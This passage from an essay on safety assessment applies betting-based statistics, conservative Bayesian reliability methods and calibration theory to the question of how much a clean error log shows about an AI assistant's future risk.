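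In *Logic of subjective probability*, Vovk also allows that some probabilities are close to objective. These come from a clearly described theory that has survived serious attempts to bet against it, and Vovk's examples are fair dice, the inheritance of colour-blindness and quantum computing. Vovk knows of no case where the forecasts of a person or group deserve the same status, because their quality "could drop suddenly for all kinds of reasons". A developer's forecasts about its next model seem much closer to those of a person or group than to the probabilities of inheriting colour-blindness.

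This account would be in trouble if two forecasters could both succeed while disagreeing. Jeffreys's law rules that out in the long run. Suppose one forecaster announces $f_i$ and another $g_i$ in round $i$. Skeptic can bet against each as if the truth lay between them, so that the two capitals satisfy

$$\sqrt{K^{\text{I}}_t\, K^{\text{II}}_t} = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{1}{H_i}, \qquad H_i = \sqrt{f_i g_i} + \sqrt{(1-f_i)(1-g_i)} .$$

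$H_i$ is 1 if the forecasts agree and smaller otherwise, so every disagreement raises the right-hand side. If a developer always forecasts 1% and an auditor 3%, at least one of the capitals reaches 100 within about 1,700 rounds. If they forecast one in a million and one in 10,000, it takes about 114,000 rounds. Parties who dispute an error rate can therefore use the law to settle it, provided that they disagree about many observable rounds. The law does not help if they agree about everyday errors and disagree only about one future catastrophe.

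### A record without failures

The betting argument gives a strong result for a system that has not failed. Suppose the assistant has completed 10,000 rounds without an error. Imagine that Forecaster had announced the true conditional risk $p_t$ in every round and that Skeptic had staked all its capital on "no error" each time. Nobody could play this game, because nobody knows $p_t$, but Ville's inequality still applies to it.

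At these odds, a round without an error multiplies the capital by $1/(1-p_t)$, and an error wipes it out. Assuming that no error was ever certain, the capital is

$$L_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{1}{1-p_i} \quad \text{while no error has occurred, and } 0 \text{ afterwards.}$$

Given the past, its expected next value is $(1-p_t) \cdot L_{t-1}/(1-p_t) + p_t \cdot 0 = L_{t-1}$. The capital is therefore a martingale, meaning a running total whose expected next value equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, it stays below 20 forever with a probability of at least 95%. While the record is clean, this means that

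$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} p_i \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{t} -\ln(1-p_i) \;<\; \ln 20 \approx 3.0 .$$

With 95% confidence, then, the conditional risks of all rounds so far add up to less than 3. Over 10,000 rounds, their average is below 0.03%. This holds even if the risk changed arbitrarily from round to round and each request depended on all earlier ones. For the same record, the one-sided Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives a weaker bound of 1.2%, because it doesn't use the fact that no errors occurred.

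The ordinary rule of three gives the same number under stronger assumptions. It supposes that rounds are independent and share one error probability $p$. The probability of $n$ rounds without an error is then $(1-p)^n$, and excluding every $p$ for which this falls below 5% leaves

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

Setting all the $p_i$ equal to $p$ in the martingale bound gives the same formula as the ordinary rule. Dropping the assumptions of independence and stability therefore loses no precision, but the martingale version bounds the average of the risks the operator has already run, rather than a single permanent property of the system.

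Neither calculation limits the risk in round 10,001 without an assumption of stability, because a new jailbreak may arrive after the last round. The ordinary rule covers the next round only because it assumes that the risk is constant. The martingale bound does not exclude a risk of 94% in the most recent round if all the earlier risks were close to zero. An operator could assume that the next risk is at most twice the past average, which would give a limit of 0.06%, but the safety case would have to defend that assumption with other evidence.

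Even if the risk per round stays constant, a short record without errors is not reassuring. A record of 10,000 clean rounds can only just rule out a constant risk of 0.03% per round, and that risk would mean a 95% chance of at least one error in the next 10,000. To lower the upper bound on the risk per round to one in a million, the operator would need about three million clean rounds.

The limit of 3 applies to the sum, however many rounds the record contains, so adding harmless requests to the log doesn't make attacks safer. If only 100 of the 10,000 requests were attacks, the average risk in those 100 could have been almost 3%. The same is true if the filter was closed in all but 100 rounds. An operator should therefore count the rounds in which harm was possible, and report attacks separately if reviewers can identify them.

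The 95% describes the procedure before anyone sees the log. Suppose a developer tests 100 systems for 10,000 rounds each, and every system has a constant risk of 0.03% per round, slightly above the limit. About five will still produce a clean record. If the developer deploys only those five, the stated bound is wrong for every deployed system. A reviewer should therefore ask how many systems and test runs the developer discarded.

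After an error, the all-or-nothing bet is worthless. A more cautious bet gives a bound that survives errors. For any $\lambda > 0$ chosen in advance, the same reasoning shows that, with 95% confidence at all times,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} p_i < \frac{3.0 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i}{1-e^{-\lambda}},$$

where the $e$ in $e^{-\lambda}$ is the usual mathematical constant. With $\lambda = 1$, a record of 10,000 rounds gives an average risk below 0.05% if it contains no errors and below 0.21% if it contains ten. The operator gives up some precision on a clean record in exchange for a bound that remains useful when the record is no longer clean.

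### Evidence that may be checked at any time

The last bound is an example of a confidence sequence. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, define it as a sequence of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ for quantities $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ that satisfies

$$P(\theta_t \in C_t \text{ for all } t \ge 1) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

An ordinary confidence interval guarantees $P(\theta_n \in C_n) \ge 1-\alpha$ only for each sample size $n$ separately. An auditor who recomputes it daily and stops at a convenient moment loses this guarantee. With a confidence sequence, the auditor can check the interval after every round, stop for any reason, and collect more data later without losing coverage.

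The e-value, which Shafer calls the betting score, measures the evidence against a hypothesis. It is Skeptic's final capital divided by the initial capital. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value's expected value is at most 1. An e-process is a running version that keeps this property no matter when the auditor decides to stop. Its current value measures the evidence at that moment. Choe and Ramdas note that the reciprocal of its highest value so far is a valid p-value. A peak of 20 therefore justifies a p-value of 0.05, even if Skeptic later lost the money.

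Shafer's example of what can go wrong without such tools is Joseph Rhine's laboratory, which studied extrasensory perception. The laboratory stopped testing each subject once the success rate looked statistically significant, and then combined the scores. Joseph Albert Greenwood, a mathematician at Duke University, tried to correct for this practice. AI evaluators face the same temptation when they can end a round of testing as soon as the results look good.

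Betting also lets researchers decide, after seeing some results, whether to go on and which experiment to run next. Shafer calls this optional continuation. Suppose an auditor tests a developer's risk forecasts on coding requests and turns a capital of 1 into 4. The auditor then decides to try medical questions, stakes the 4 and ends with 24. The 24 is valid evidence against the forecasts, even though nobody planned the second test. The forecasts may also come from a neural network or a physical model, since the method requires only odds to bet at.

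### Comparing two forecasters

Choe and Ramdas use these tools to ask which of two forecasters has been better. They give each forecast $f$ of an outcome $y$ a score, such as the Brier score $1-(f-y)^2$, and consider

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} E_{i-1}\big[S(f_i, y_i) - S(g_i, y_i)\big].$$

Here $S$ is the score, $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the two forecasts, and $E_{i-1}$ is the expectation just before the outcome. The log contains only the observed score differences, whose average is $\hat\Delta_t$. In the simplest version of the method, Skeptic bets that $\hat\Delta_t$ will stray from $\Delta_t$. For the Brier score and a fixed $\lambda > 0$, Ville's inequality gives

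$$|\hat\Delta_t - \Delta_t| < \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{\lambda t} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \quad \text{for all } t, \text{ with probability at least } 1-\alpha .$$

The main method adapts to the observed variance and gives narrower intervals. Neither version assumes that the outcomes follow a stable pattern. The probability of each outcome may even depend on both forecasts.

They applied the main method to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. From about the 10,000th game onwards, the 95% confidence sequence indicated that the Las Vegas odds had been better on average over most of the period. A developer and an outside evaluator could settle a dispute over two risk forecasts in the same way if both had forecast the same labelled rounds. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to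 larger groups of models, with case studies on Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

The target $\Delta_t$ is average performance up to the present. Choe and Ramdas chose it over a stricter hypothesis from earlier work, that one forecaster is at least as good as the other in every round. Rejecting that hypothesis would show only that the other forecaster was better at some point, which is rarely surprising. But a forecaster can have the better average over 25,165 games despite doing worse throughout the latest season. Similarly, a risk monitor's better average may come from its performance against an older model or before attackers changed their methods.

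## View five: a safe record needs prior grounds for confidence

Engineers who assess software for nuclear plants and aircraft have long faced the problem that the betting argument could not solve. A clean record puts an upper limit on the risk that a system has already run, but a claim about the next period needs further support. These engineers therefore combine the record with what they knew beforehand about how the developers designed and verified the system and how similar systems have behaved. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Bishop developed this approach in Britain and John Rushby in the United States, and Xingyu Zhao and Kizito Salako have since extended it.

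In slides on autonomous vehicles, Strigini (2021) writes that "operational testing alone cannot give confidence of safety" over longer future operation. Zhao, Robu and colleagues add in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that earlier calculations of the necessary mileage ignored everything known before the tests. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), 90% prior confidence that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than required reduces the necessary driving without a fatality from 275 million miles to 69 million.

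### From exchangeable rounds to an unknown failure rate

The view rests on a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. Suppose an assessor regards the assistant's rounds as exchangeable, however long the sequence goes on. De Finetti showed that the assessor's probability for any particular log of $n$ rounds with $s$ errors must then have the form

$$P(e_1, \dots, e_n) = \int_0^1 x^{s}(1-x)^{n-s}\, dF(x).$$

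The assessor therefore reasons as if the system had a fixed but unknown failure rate $x$, with each round an independent draw at that rate. The distribution $F$, called the prior, states how probable the assessor considers each value of $x$ before seeing the log. After $n$ clean rounds, the probability that the next $m$ will also be clean is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-x)^{n+m}\, dF(x)}{\int_0^1 (1-x)^{n}\, dF(x)} .$$

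This is a statement about future risk, but its value depends heavily on $F$. Suppose three assessors accept exchangeability, have read the same log of 10,000 clean rounds, and calculate the probability that the next 10,000 will also be clean. The first started with a uniform prior, in which every failure rate is equally plausible, and gets 50%. The second gave 90% probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, spread the rest uniformly, and gets more than 99.99%. The third was certain that the rate is 0.1%, so she regards the record as luck and gets about 0.005%.

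This is consistent with conformal prediction. Exchangeability alone limits the probability of $n$ clean rounds followed by an error to $1/(n+1)$, by the same ranking argument. But that is the probability before anyone has seen the log. The assessor needs a prior to calculate the probability of an error in the next round given the log.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors could defend a complete prior. Design reviews and verification might justify 75% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, but they could hardly justify a probability for every other range. Bishop and co-authors therefore introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then uses the record to update every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest resulting confidence.

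Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the simplest case. Suppose the safety case requires a failure rate of at most $b = 10^{-4}$, and the assessor is 75% confident beforehand that it is at most $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. The least favourable prior makes the good systems as bad as the stated belief allows, so it puts the whole 75% at exactly $\epsilon$. It also makes the bad systems as hard to detect as possible, so it puts the remaining 25% just above $b$. After $n$ clean rounds, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

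$$\frac{0.75\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{0.75\,(1-\epsilon)^n + 0.25\,(1-b)^n} .$$

For 30,000 clean rounds, the first term is $0.75 \times 0.741 = 0.556$ and the second is $0.25 \times 0.050 = 0.012$, which gives 98%. Anyone who accepts the 75% and the independence of the rounds must be at least that confident. They don't have to believe the least favourable prior, which is used only to find the lowest confidence consistent with the stated belief.

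This caution can require far more testing than a convenient prior does. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many demands (occasions on which the system has to act) must pass without failure to justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will too. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, with boundaries at $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, and take the worst case within each range, which raises the answer to 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the shape of the prior inside those ranges, which an assessor would rarely be able to justify.

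### When more clean tests lower confidence

Both calculations assume that, for a given failure rate, the tests are independent. Assessors often have reason to doubt this. For example, the inputs might all come from a period when operation was easy, or the procedure for checking results might miss some kinds of failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include such doubts in the calculation using a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973.

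The model has two parameters. The probability of failure on any given test is $x$, and the probability that another failure follows a failure is $\lambda$. For the overall failure rate to stay at $x$, a failure must follow a clean test with probability $r = (1-\lambda)x/(1-x)$. A run of $n$ clean tests needs a clean start and then $n-1$ steps without a failure, so its probability is

$$(1-x)\,(1-r)^{n-1} .$$

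If $\lambda = x$, then $r = x$, so the tests are independent and the formula reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $x$, failures cluster, and so do successes. If $\lambda = 1$, then $r = 0$, so every later test has the same result as the first, and the probability of a clean record is $1-x$ however long the record is. A system whose probability of failure per test is slightly above 1 in 10,000 would then have a probability of just under 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

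Return to the assessor with 75% confidence in a failure rate of at most $10^{-5}$, and add a 5% suspicion that failures cluster. In the worst case, the whole 5% belongs to systems that miss the requirement and have $\lambda = 1$. The lower limit on confidence becomes

$$\frac{0.75\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{0.75\,(1-\epsilon)^n + 0.20\,(1-b)^n + 0.05\,(1-b)} .$$

The table shows how this limit changes with the number of failure-free tests. The last column is for an assessor who is 75% confident that the failure rate is exactly zero.

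| Clean tests | Independence taken for granted | 5% suspicion of clustering | 5% suspicion, 75% for no faults at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 94% |

With the suspicion, confidence rises at first because clean tests eliminate the bad systems whose failures are independent. It peaks at about 36,000 tests and then falls. Even a good system with a failure rate of one in 100,000 has only about a 0.005% chance of passing all of a million independent tests. If failures cluster perfectly, such a record is nearly certain, so clustering gradually becomes the better explanation.

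Salako and Zhao find the same pattern with three more conventional priors, all with a mean failure rate of $10^{-4}$. Their assessors begin with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the system meets the $10^{-4}$ requirement, and assign 5% probability each to clustering and to its opposite, in which failures and successes tend to alternate. In all three cases, confidence at first stays close to the figure for independent tests, then peaks and declines. Salako and Zhao prove that with a continuous prior, confidence tends to zero whenever the assessor gives clustering any probability. Suspecting alternation makes no visible difference, because a long clean record is strong evidence against it.

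Even a very slight doubt about independence can matter. In an example from the other paper, Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who has seen 100,000 clean tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$. If they give clustering a 0.35% chance, that limit rises to 0.1, about two thousand times higher. The limit rises so much because a perfectly clustered system with failure rate $b$ passes every test with probability $1-b$, which falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9 as $b$ rises from one in 10,000 to one in 10.

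Developers should not take the peak as a reason to stop testing. Clean tests past that point are less informative about the system and more informative about the testing, so the assessor should investigate the testing. For the assistant, an operator could slip drafts known to be harmful into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers catch them, a blind spot becomes a less plausible explanation for the clean log.

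Salako and Zhao point out that real failures can help too, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out perfect clustering, so confidence can approach certainty if enough clean tests follow. Their example is autonomous vehicles with a limit of one fatal event per 100 million miles, where each additional failure greatly increases the mileage required. If the assessor's initial suspicion of clustering is at least as strong as the confidence in the system, isolated failures leave the guaranteed confidence at zero, whatever the later results.

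### A system that may have no faults

The last column of the table never falls. A system without faults has a 100% chance of a clean record of any length, so no explanation can overtake it. In the formula, $\epsilon = 0$ turns the factor $(1-\epsilon)^n$ into 1, and confidence climbs towards

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-b)\,\phi} ,$$

where $\theta$ is the prior probability of no faults and $\phi$ the suspicion of clustering. With 75% and 5%, this is about 94%. More tests cannot raise it further, because a faultless system and a test that can never reveal a fault both predict a clean record. Only evidence of another kind can separate them.

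A tiny failure rate works almost as well as no faults for a long time. If the 75% confidence is in a failure rate of at most one in 100 million, confidence after ten million clean rounds is still 93%. It starts to drop noticeably only as the record approaches 100 million rounds. So for many purposes, an assessor can replace "no faults" with "a failure rate far below one divided by the number of rounds we care about".

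Salako and Zhao apply the strict version to nuclear reactor protection systems. Some of these have one simple function, to shut the reactor down, and engineers can verify them thoroughly enough to argue for a 70% probability of no faults.

### Staged deployment

A prior probability of no faults may also explain how aircraft certification works. Airliners are required to be safe enough that no catastrophic failure is expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) notes that Airbus A320s had already made more than 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might number about a thousand. No test programme could show directly that an aircraft meets the requirement. Certification instead relies on detailed checks of the software's requirements and code, with 71 objectives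 for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels the paper lists. The checks rarely find faults, and the paper argues that they mainly provide confidence that there are none.

If $p$ is the probability of no faults and $x$ is the failure rate of a faulty system, the probability of surviving $n$ flights is

$$p + (1-p)(1-x)^n .$$

The first term doesn't shrink with $n$, so a high enough $p$ gives confidence for the whole life of the fleet. The second term accounts for the possibility that the software is faulty, and a record of safe operation adds confidence in that case. At certification, the regulator needs confidence only in an initial period with a small fleet, for example the first six months. If that period passes safely, it supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. Rushby and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about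 current practice and propose to test it, for example by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met the same objectives would ever fail.

Bishop and colleagues turned the idea into a method for deciding how fast to expand. They assume only a prior probability $p$ of no faults and take the worst case over everything else. Suppose the past record is clean and the coming period is $k$ times as long. The worst case puts the remaining probability on a single failure rate, low enough to have survived the past and high enough to be dangerous in the future. The probability of a clean coming period is then at least

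$$\min_{0 \le u \le 1} \frac{p + (1-p)\,u^{k+1}}{p + (1-p)\,u} ,$$

where $u$ is the chance that the faulty system would have survived the past. The result depends on the ratio of future to past operation but not on the length of either. The table gives the prior probability of no faults that a developer needs for three levels of confidence.

| Coming period relative to the past record | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
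|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

For the assistant, 10,000 clean rounds and an 82% prior give at least 95% confidence that the next 10,000 rounds will be clean. Without such a prior, the betting argument could not rule out a 95% chance of an error in the same period, even with a constant failure rate. The bottom row shows that, to be confident about a period much longer than the record, the developer must already have nearly all the confidence it wants.

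Expansion uses up the allowance faster. With $k = 5$ and a fleet of constant size, two months without a failure cover the next ten. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, a failure-free year covers only about the next year and a half. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, production quadruples after five years, and the period covered drops from 7.2 years to 4.5. AI services can grow faster still. If traffic doubles every month, the period covered is $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 months, however long the service has run without a failure.

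*SCSC Talk* (2022), the abstract of a lecture on assurance for autonomous vehicles, objects that such bootstrapping exposes other road users to undue risk, even when the argument is that the vehicle is "probably perfect". The objection has force because, with an 82% prior, the initial guarantee against any failure is also only 82%, although every stage may be labelled 95%. The people exposed to the remaining risk have usually not agreed to the prior. The lecture proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead of test mileage. Staged deployment is easier to defend where an early failure does limited damage, because the small first stage then contains most of the harm.

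A single failure also ends the argument, because it proves that the system has faults and the assessor has stated no other belief that limits how bad a faulty system can be. In the worst case, the failure rate is close to 1, and the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can avoid this with an additional belief, backed by evidence, that the system is very reliable even if it isn't perfect. They also warn against fixing the fault and restarting the count. Keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix changed nothing is more cautious.

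### Changed contexts and incomplete logs

The calculations so far assume that neither the system nor its use changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) relaxes this assumption for a vehicle that has driven safely in winter and will now be used in summer. The winter record is still useful evidence, but treating it as fully relevant to summer would be rash. The paper therefore adds to the prior a 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Traffic and weather data support this belief, since adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving in the paper's example.

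The old evidence then counts, but for much less than new evidence would. A thousand clean winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 clean summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because that record cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse. The model covers only an unchanged vehicle, with software updates left to future work. For the AI assistant, the hard part would be justifying the 90%. A developer may have good grounds to think that a new group of office users is no more dangerous than the old one, but not that next month's attackers will be no more skilled than last month's.

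Logs can also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a vehicle monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict target and wants 95% confidence that it meets a looser limit. Whether the log can show the type of failure makes no difference while the record is clean, but it matters a great deal after one failure.

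Suppose the log identifies the failure as a false alarm, and the assessor has assumed only that the total failure rate isn't zero. In the worst case, a good monitor practically never raises false alarms, so this one is almost conclusive evidence that the monitor is bad. The guaranteed confidence drops to zero, and no later record restores it. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a good monitor could have produced it by missing a danger, and a finite number of clean results restores the 95% confidence. The less detailed log therefore supports more confidence, even when the assessor uses it conservatively. Assuming a minimum rate for each type of failure makes recovery possible with the detailed log too, but the assessor needs separate evidence for those rates. An operator of a filter should therefore record whether each failure was a harmful release or a needless block.

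### Where the prior comes from

Critics can fairly ask where the 75% or the 82% comes from. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that a prior exists for anyone who judges the rounds exchangeable, but it doesn't determine which prior is reasonable. Bishop and colleagues give two examples in which confidence based on careful development was badly wrong. Early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

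The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad includes independent tests, robustness analyses, the rigour of development, and experience with comparable systems as sources of evidence. Formal methods for eliciting expert judgement can turn this evidence into probabilities, as in NUREG-1150, a large American study of nuclear risk. These methods open the judgement to inspection and reduce known biases, but they do not make it objectively correct. If several values are defensible, the assessor should report how the conclusion changes between them.

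Frontier AI developers have little of this experience. An aviation regulator can check how often software that met the same objectives has failed over decades, whereas each generation of AI models differs from the last in size, training and abilities. The developer also benefits from a high prior. Conservative Bayesian inference makes these problems easier to see, though it doesn't remove them. If a reviewer doubts the 82% and uses 50% instead, the guaranteed confidence for an equally long period falls from 95% to 83% with the same record.

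### Can a language model be free of faults?

Bishop and colleagues think a failure rate of zero is plausible for very simple systems, but not generally for the control of autonomous vehicles, which depends on machine learning. One of their suggestions is to look for a zero failure rate in a simpler component. A monitor that brakes when an obstacle is too close can be much easier to verify than the network that plans the route, at least in a factory or a mine. They doubt that such monitors can recognise every dangerous situation in city traffic.

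For neural networks, even the meaning of "no faults" is unclear. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) divide a classifier's error into three parts. The first arises because training did not find the best network of the chosen design, and the second because even that network would fall short of the best possible classifier. The third remains for any classifier, since people label some inputs differently. They suggest that "possible perfection" should mean that the first two parts are zero. Reviewers will disagree about the assistant's borderline drafts, so its error rate can't be zero either. But they should seldom disagree about whether a draft contains working instructions for a weapon, so the third part may be negligible for harms that clear.

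The more serious problem is that some users search for faults. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in some 5,000 years of use. A system full of such faults can be very reliable for ordinary users. But an attacker who searches for an input that triggers one may find it in an afternoon and can then use it every day. Zhao therefore separates reliability from security and warns that the risk from adaptive attackers need not follow the pattern of ordinary use. Against such attackers, a tiny failure rate is a poor substitute for having no faults.

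It is thus hard to justify a substantial prior probability of no faults for a language model that answers almost any request. Such a prior is easier to justify when something makes the harm impossible. An assistant without network access cannot send data to an outside server, whatever the prompt, and engineers can verify the restriction without understanding the model. Inability arguments work the same way. If a model lacks the knowledge to help design a new pathogen, its failure rate for that harm is zero for every user, including the most skilled attacker. A developer could estimate the probability that the model lacks this ability, based on attempts to elicit it, and use that probability as $p$ in the calculations above. The developer would have to justify the number again for each more capable model, because a clean record from a model that couldn't do the damage is weak evidence about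 one that might.

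## Does good calibration show knowledge of the risk?

A developer might ask a regulator to trust its risk forecasts because its earlier ones were calibrated: for example, about 1% of the rounds to which it gave a 1% risk ended in an error. People trust weather forecasters on similar grounds, and studies from the 1970s found that experienced forecasters were well calibrated on the whole. Statisticians, game theorists and philosophers have argued since 1982 about what such a record shows, and most of their results weaken the developer's case.

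### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considers a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they never commit him to a set of bets that is certain to lose. He starts with a probability distribution over all possible sequences and updates it after every outcome. A critic then chooses which rounds to check. The critic may use any rule that depends only on what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as all rounds with a forecast near 30%, or all rounds that follow an error. Let $\xi_t$ be 1 if the critic selects round $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $f_t$ be the forecast and $e_t$ the outcome. Dawid's theorem is that

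$$\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t\,(e_t - f_t)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t} \to 0$$

with probability one according to the forecaster's own distribution, as long as the critic keeps selecting rounds forever.

The proof uses a martingale. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each difference $e_t - f_t$ has an expected value of zero given the past, and its variance is at most 1/4. Under the same probabilities, the average difference over 10,000 selected rounds therefore has a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point.

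Suppose that a coherent forecaster names a median for the next day's temperature every day, and that 80 of the first 100 temperatures turn out higher. By his own probabilities, the chance of at least 80 was below one in a billion. Yet he must still give a probability of one half to the next temperature exceeding his next median, by the definition of a median. If he corrects his forecasts based on his record, he is incoherent. Dawid concluded that forecasters should correct their forecasts anyway and treat their own distribution as tentatively as they would treat a computer model. He admitted that this shook his confidence in coherence as a universal standard.

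Joseph Kadane, in a published comment on the paper, accepted the theorem but found its conclusion unremarkable. Coherence is a weak requirement, and even someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day meets it. Kadane also asked which finite run of outcomes should persuade a forecaster of miscalibration, since the theorem concerns a limit, which no finite run can settle. A developer's sincere certainty of being calibrated is therefore no evidence in a safety case, because coherence alone produces that certainty.

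The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld drew a similar conclusion in 1985. Every coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated in the long run, so that expectation is no reason to prefer one forecaster to another. In the short run, he argued, forecasters can improve their calibration scores by hiding what they know. Suppose a developer has announced a 10% risk in each of 19 rounds, one of which ended in an error, and now has good reason to put the risk in round 20 at 90%. If it announces 10% again and an error occurs, it will be perfectly calibrated, with two errors in 20 rounds. If no error occurs, the error rate will be 5%, compared with the announced 10%. Announcing 90% would give it a worse calibration score in either case, so a regulator who rewarded calibration alone would give the developer an incentive to suppress the warning.

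### A sequence that defeats any fixed rule

Dawid had doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of events. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. Calibration fails, for example, if an event's probability is $x + 1/2$ when the forecast $x$ is at most one half and $1 - x$ when it is larger, so that the probability never equals the forecast. Events forecast at 10% happen 60% of the time, and events forecast at 90% happen 10% of the time.

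Dawid's comment on the proof gave a simpler construction, also used in the betting game, in which the event occurs exactly when its forecast is below one half. The table applies this construction to a standard rule that forecasts $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ events in $n$ rounds.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
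| Event | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

In the long run, forecasts and outcomes both average one half. But the event always occurs when the forecast is below 50% and never occurs when it is 50% or higher, so the forecasts are wrong by at least 50 percentage points in both groups. The same errors occur with any rule that fixes its forecast from past data.

An attacker would need to both cause and prevent errors at will to do this to the AI assistant's operator, and few attackers have that much control. But an attacker who can see the operator's current risk estimate can at least attack when it is low.

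Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on uncountably many sequences, and concluded that miscalibration is as normal as calibration. Dawid replied that these sequences must still be sparse in an intuitive sense, because every forecaster who computes coherent probabilities gives them a total probability of zero. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), Belot instead uses a topological measure of size, by which the sequences on which a given system is calibrated are rare.

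His proof imagines two players who take turns extending a sequence. However well the forecaster has done so far, the second player can ruin the forecaster's calibration by following Dawid's construction for long enough. After 10,000 rounds of perfect calibration, another 10,000 are enough to raise the average discrepancy to 25 percentage points, either among forecasts below one half or among the rest. Belot asks how rationality can require forecasters to be certain of a success that is so rare among the possible sequences.

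Neither measure of size determines how likely miscalibration is. A fair coin almost surely produces a sequence in which the share of heads approaches one half, but those sequences too are rare in the topological sense. Belot's argument does show that any record, however good, can continue in ways that ruin the forecaster's calibration. Dawid's reply rules out those continuations only by relying on the forecaster's own probabilities, which are in dispute. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further than either and calls limiting frequencies irrelevant to the probability of any particular event.

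### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), found that a forecaster can escape the construction by randomising. Their forecaster is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run on every sequence, without knowing anything about how the outcomes arise. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that it "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

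Hart had found a short proof in 1995. Let the forecaster use only $N$ different forecasts, evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The calibration error after $T$ rounds is

$$K_T = \sum_{d} \frac{n(d)}{T}\,\big|\bar e(d) - d\big| ,$$

where $n(d)$ is the number of rounds with forecast $d$ and $\bar e(d)$ is the share of those rounds in which the event occurred. An adversary chooses the outcomes and wants this error to be large.

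1. Suppose that the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, which may itself involve chance. She could then work out the probability of the event in every round and announce the nearest permitted forecast.
2. Rounding would cost her at most $1/(2N)$. Chance deviations would add at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$ on average, which is also no more than $1/(2N)$ once $T \ge N^3$. Her expected calibration error would then be at most $1/N$.
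3. For every strategy of the adversary, the forecaster therefore has a good reply. The game has finitely many moves, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It turns "a good reply to every strategy" into "one randomised strategy that is good against all of them".

The third step shows that the guarantee still holds when the forecaster has no knowledge of the adversary. The proof doesn't construct her strategy, but researchers have since found explicit strategies, some very simple. Defensive forecasting is one way to derive them.

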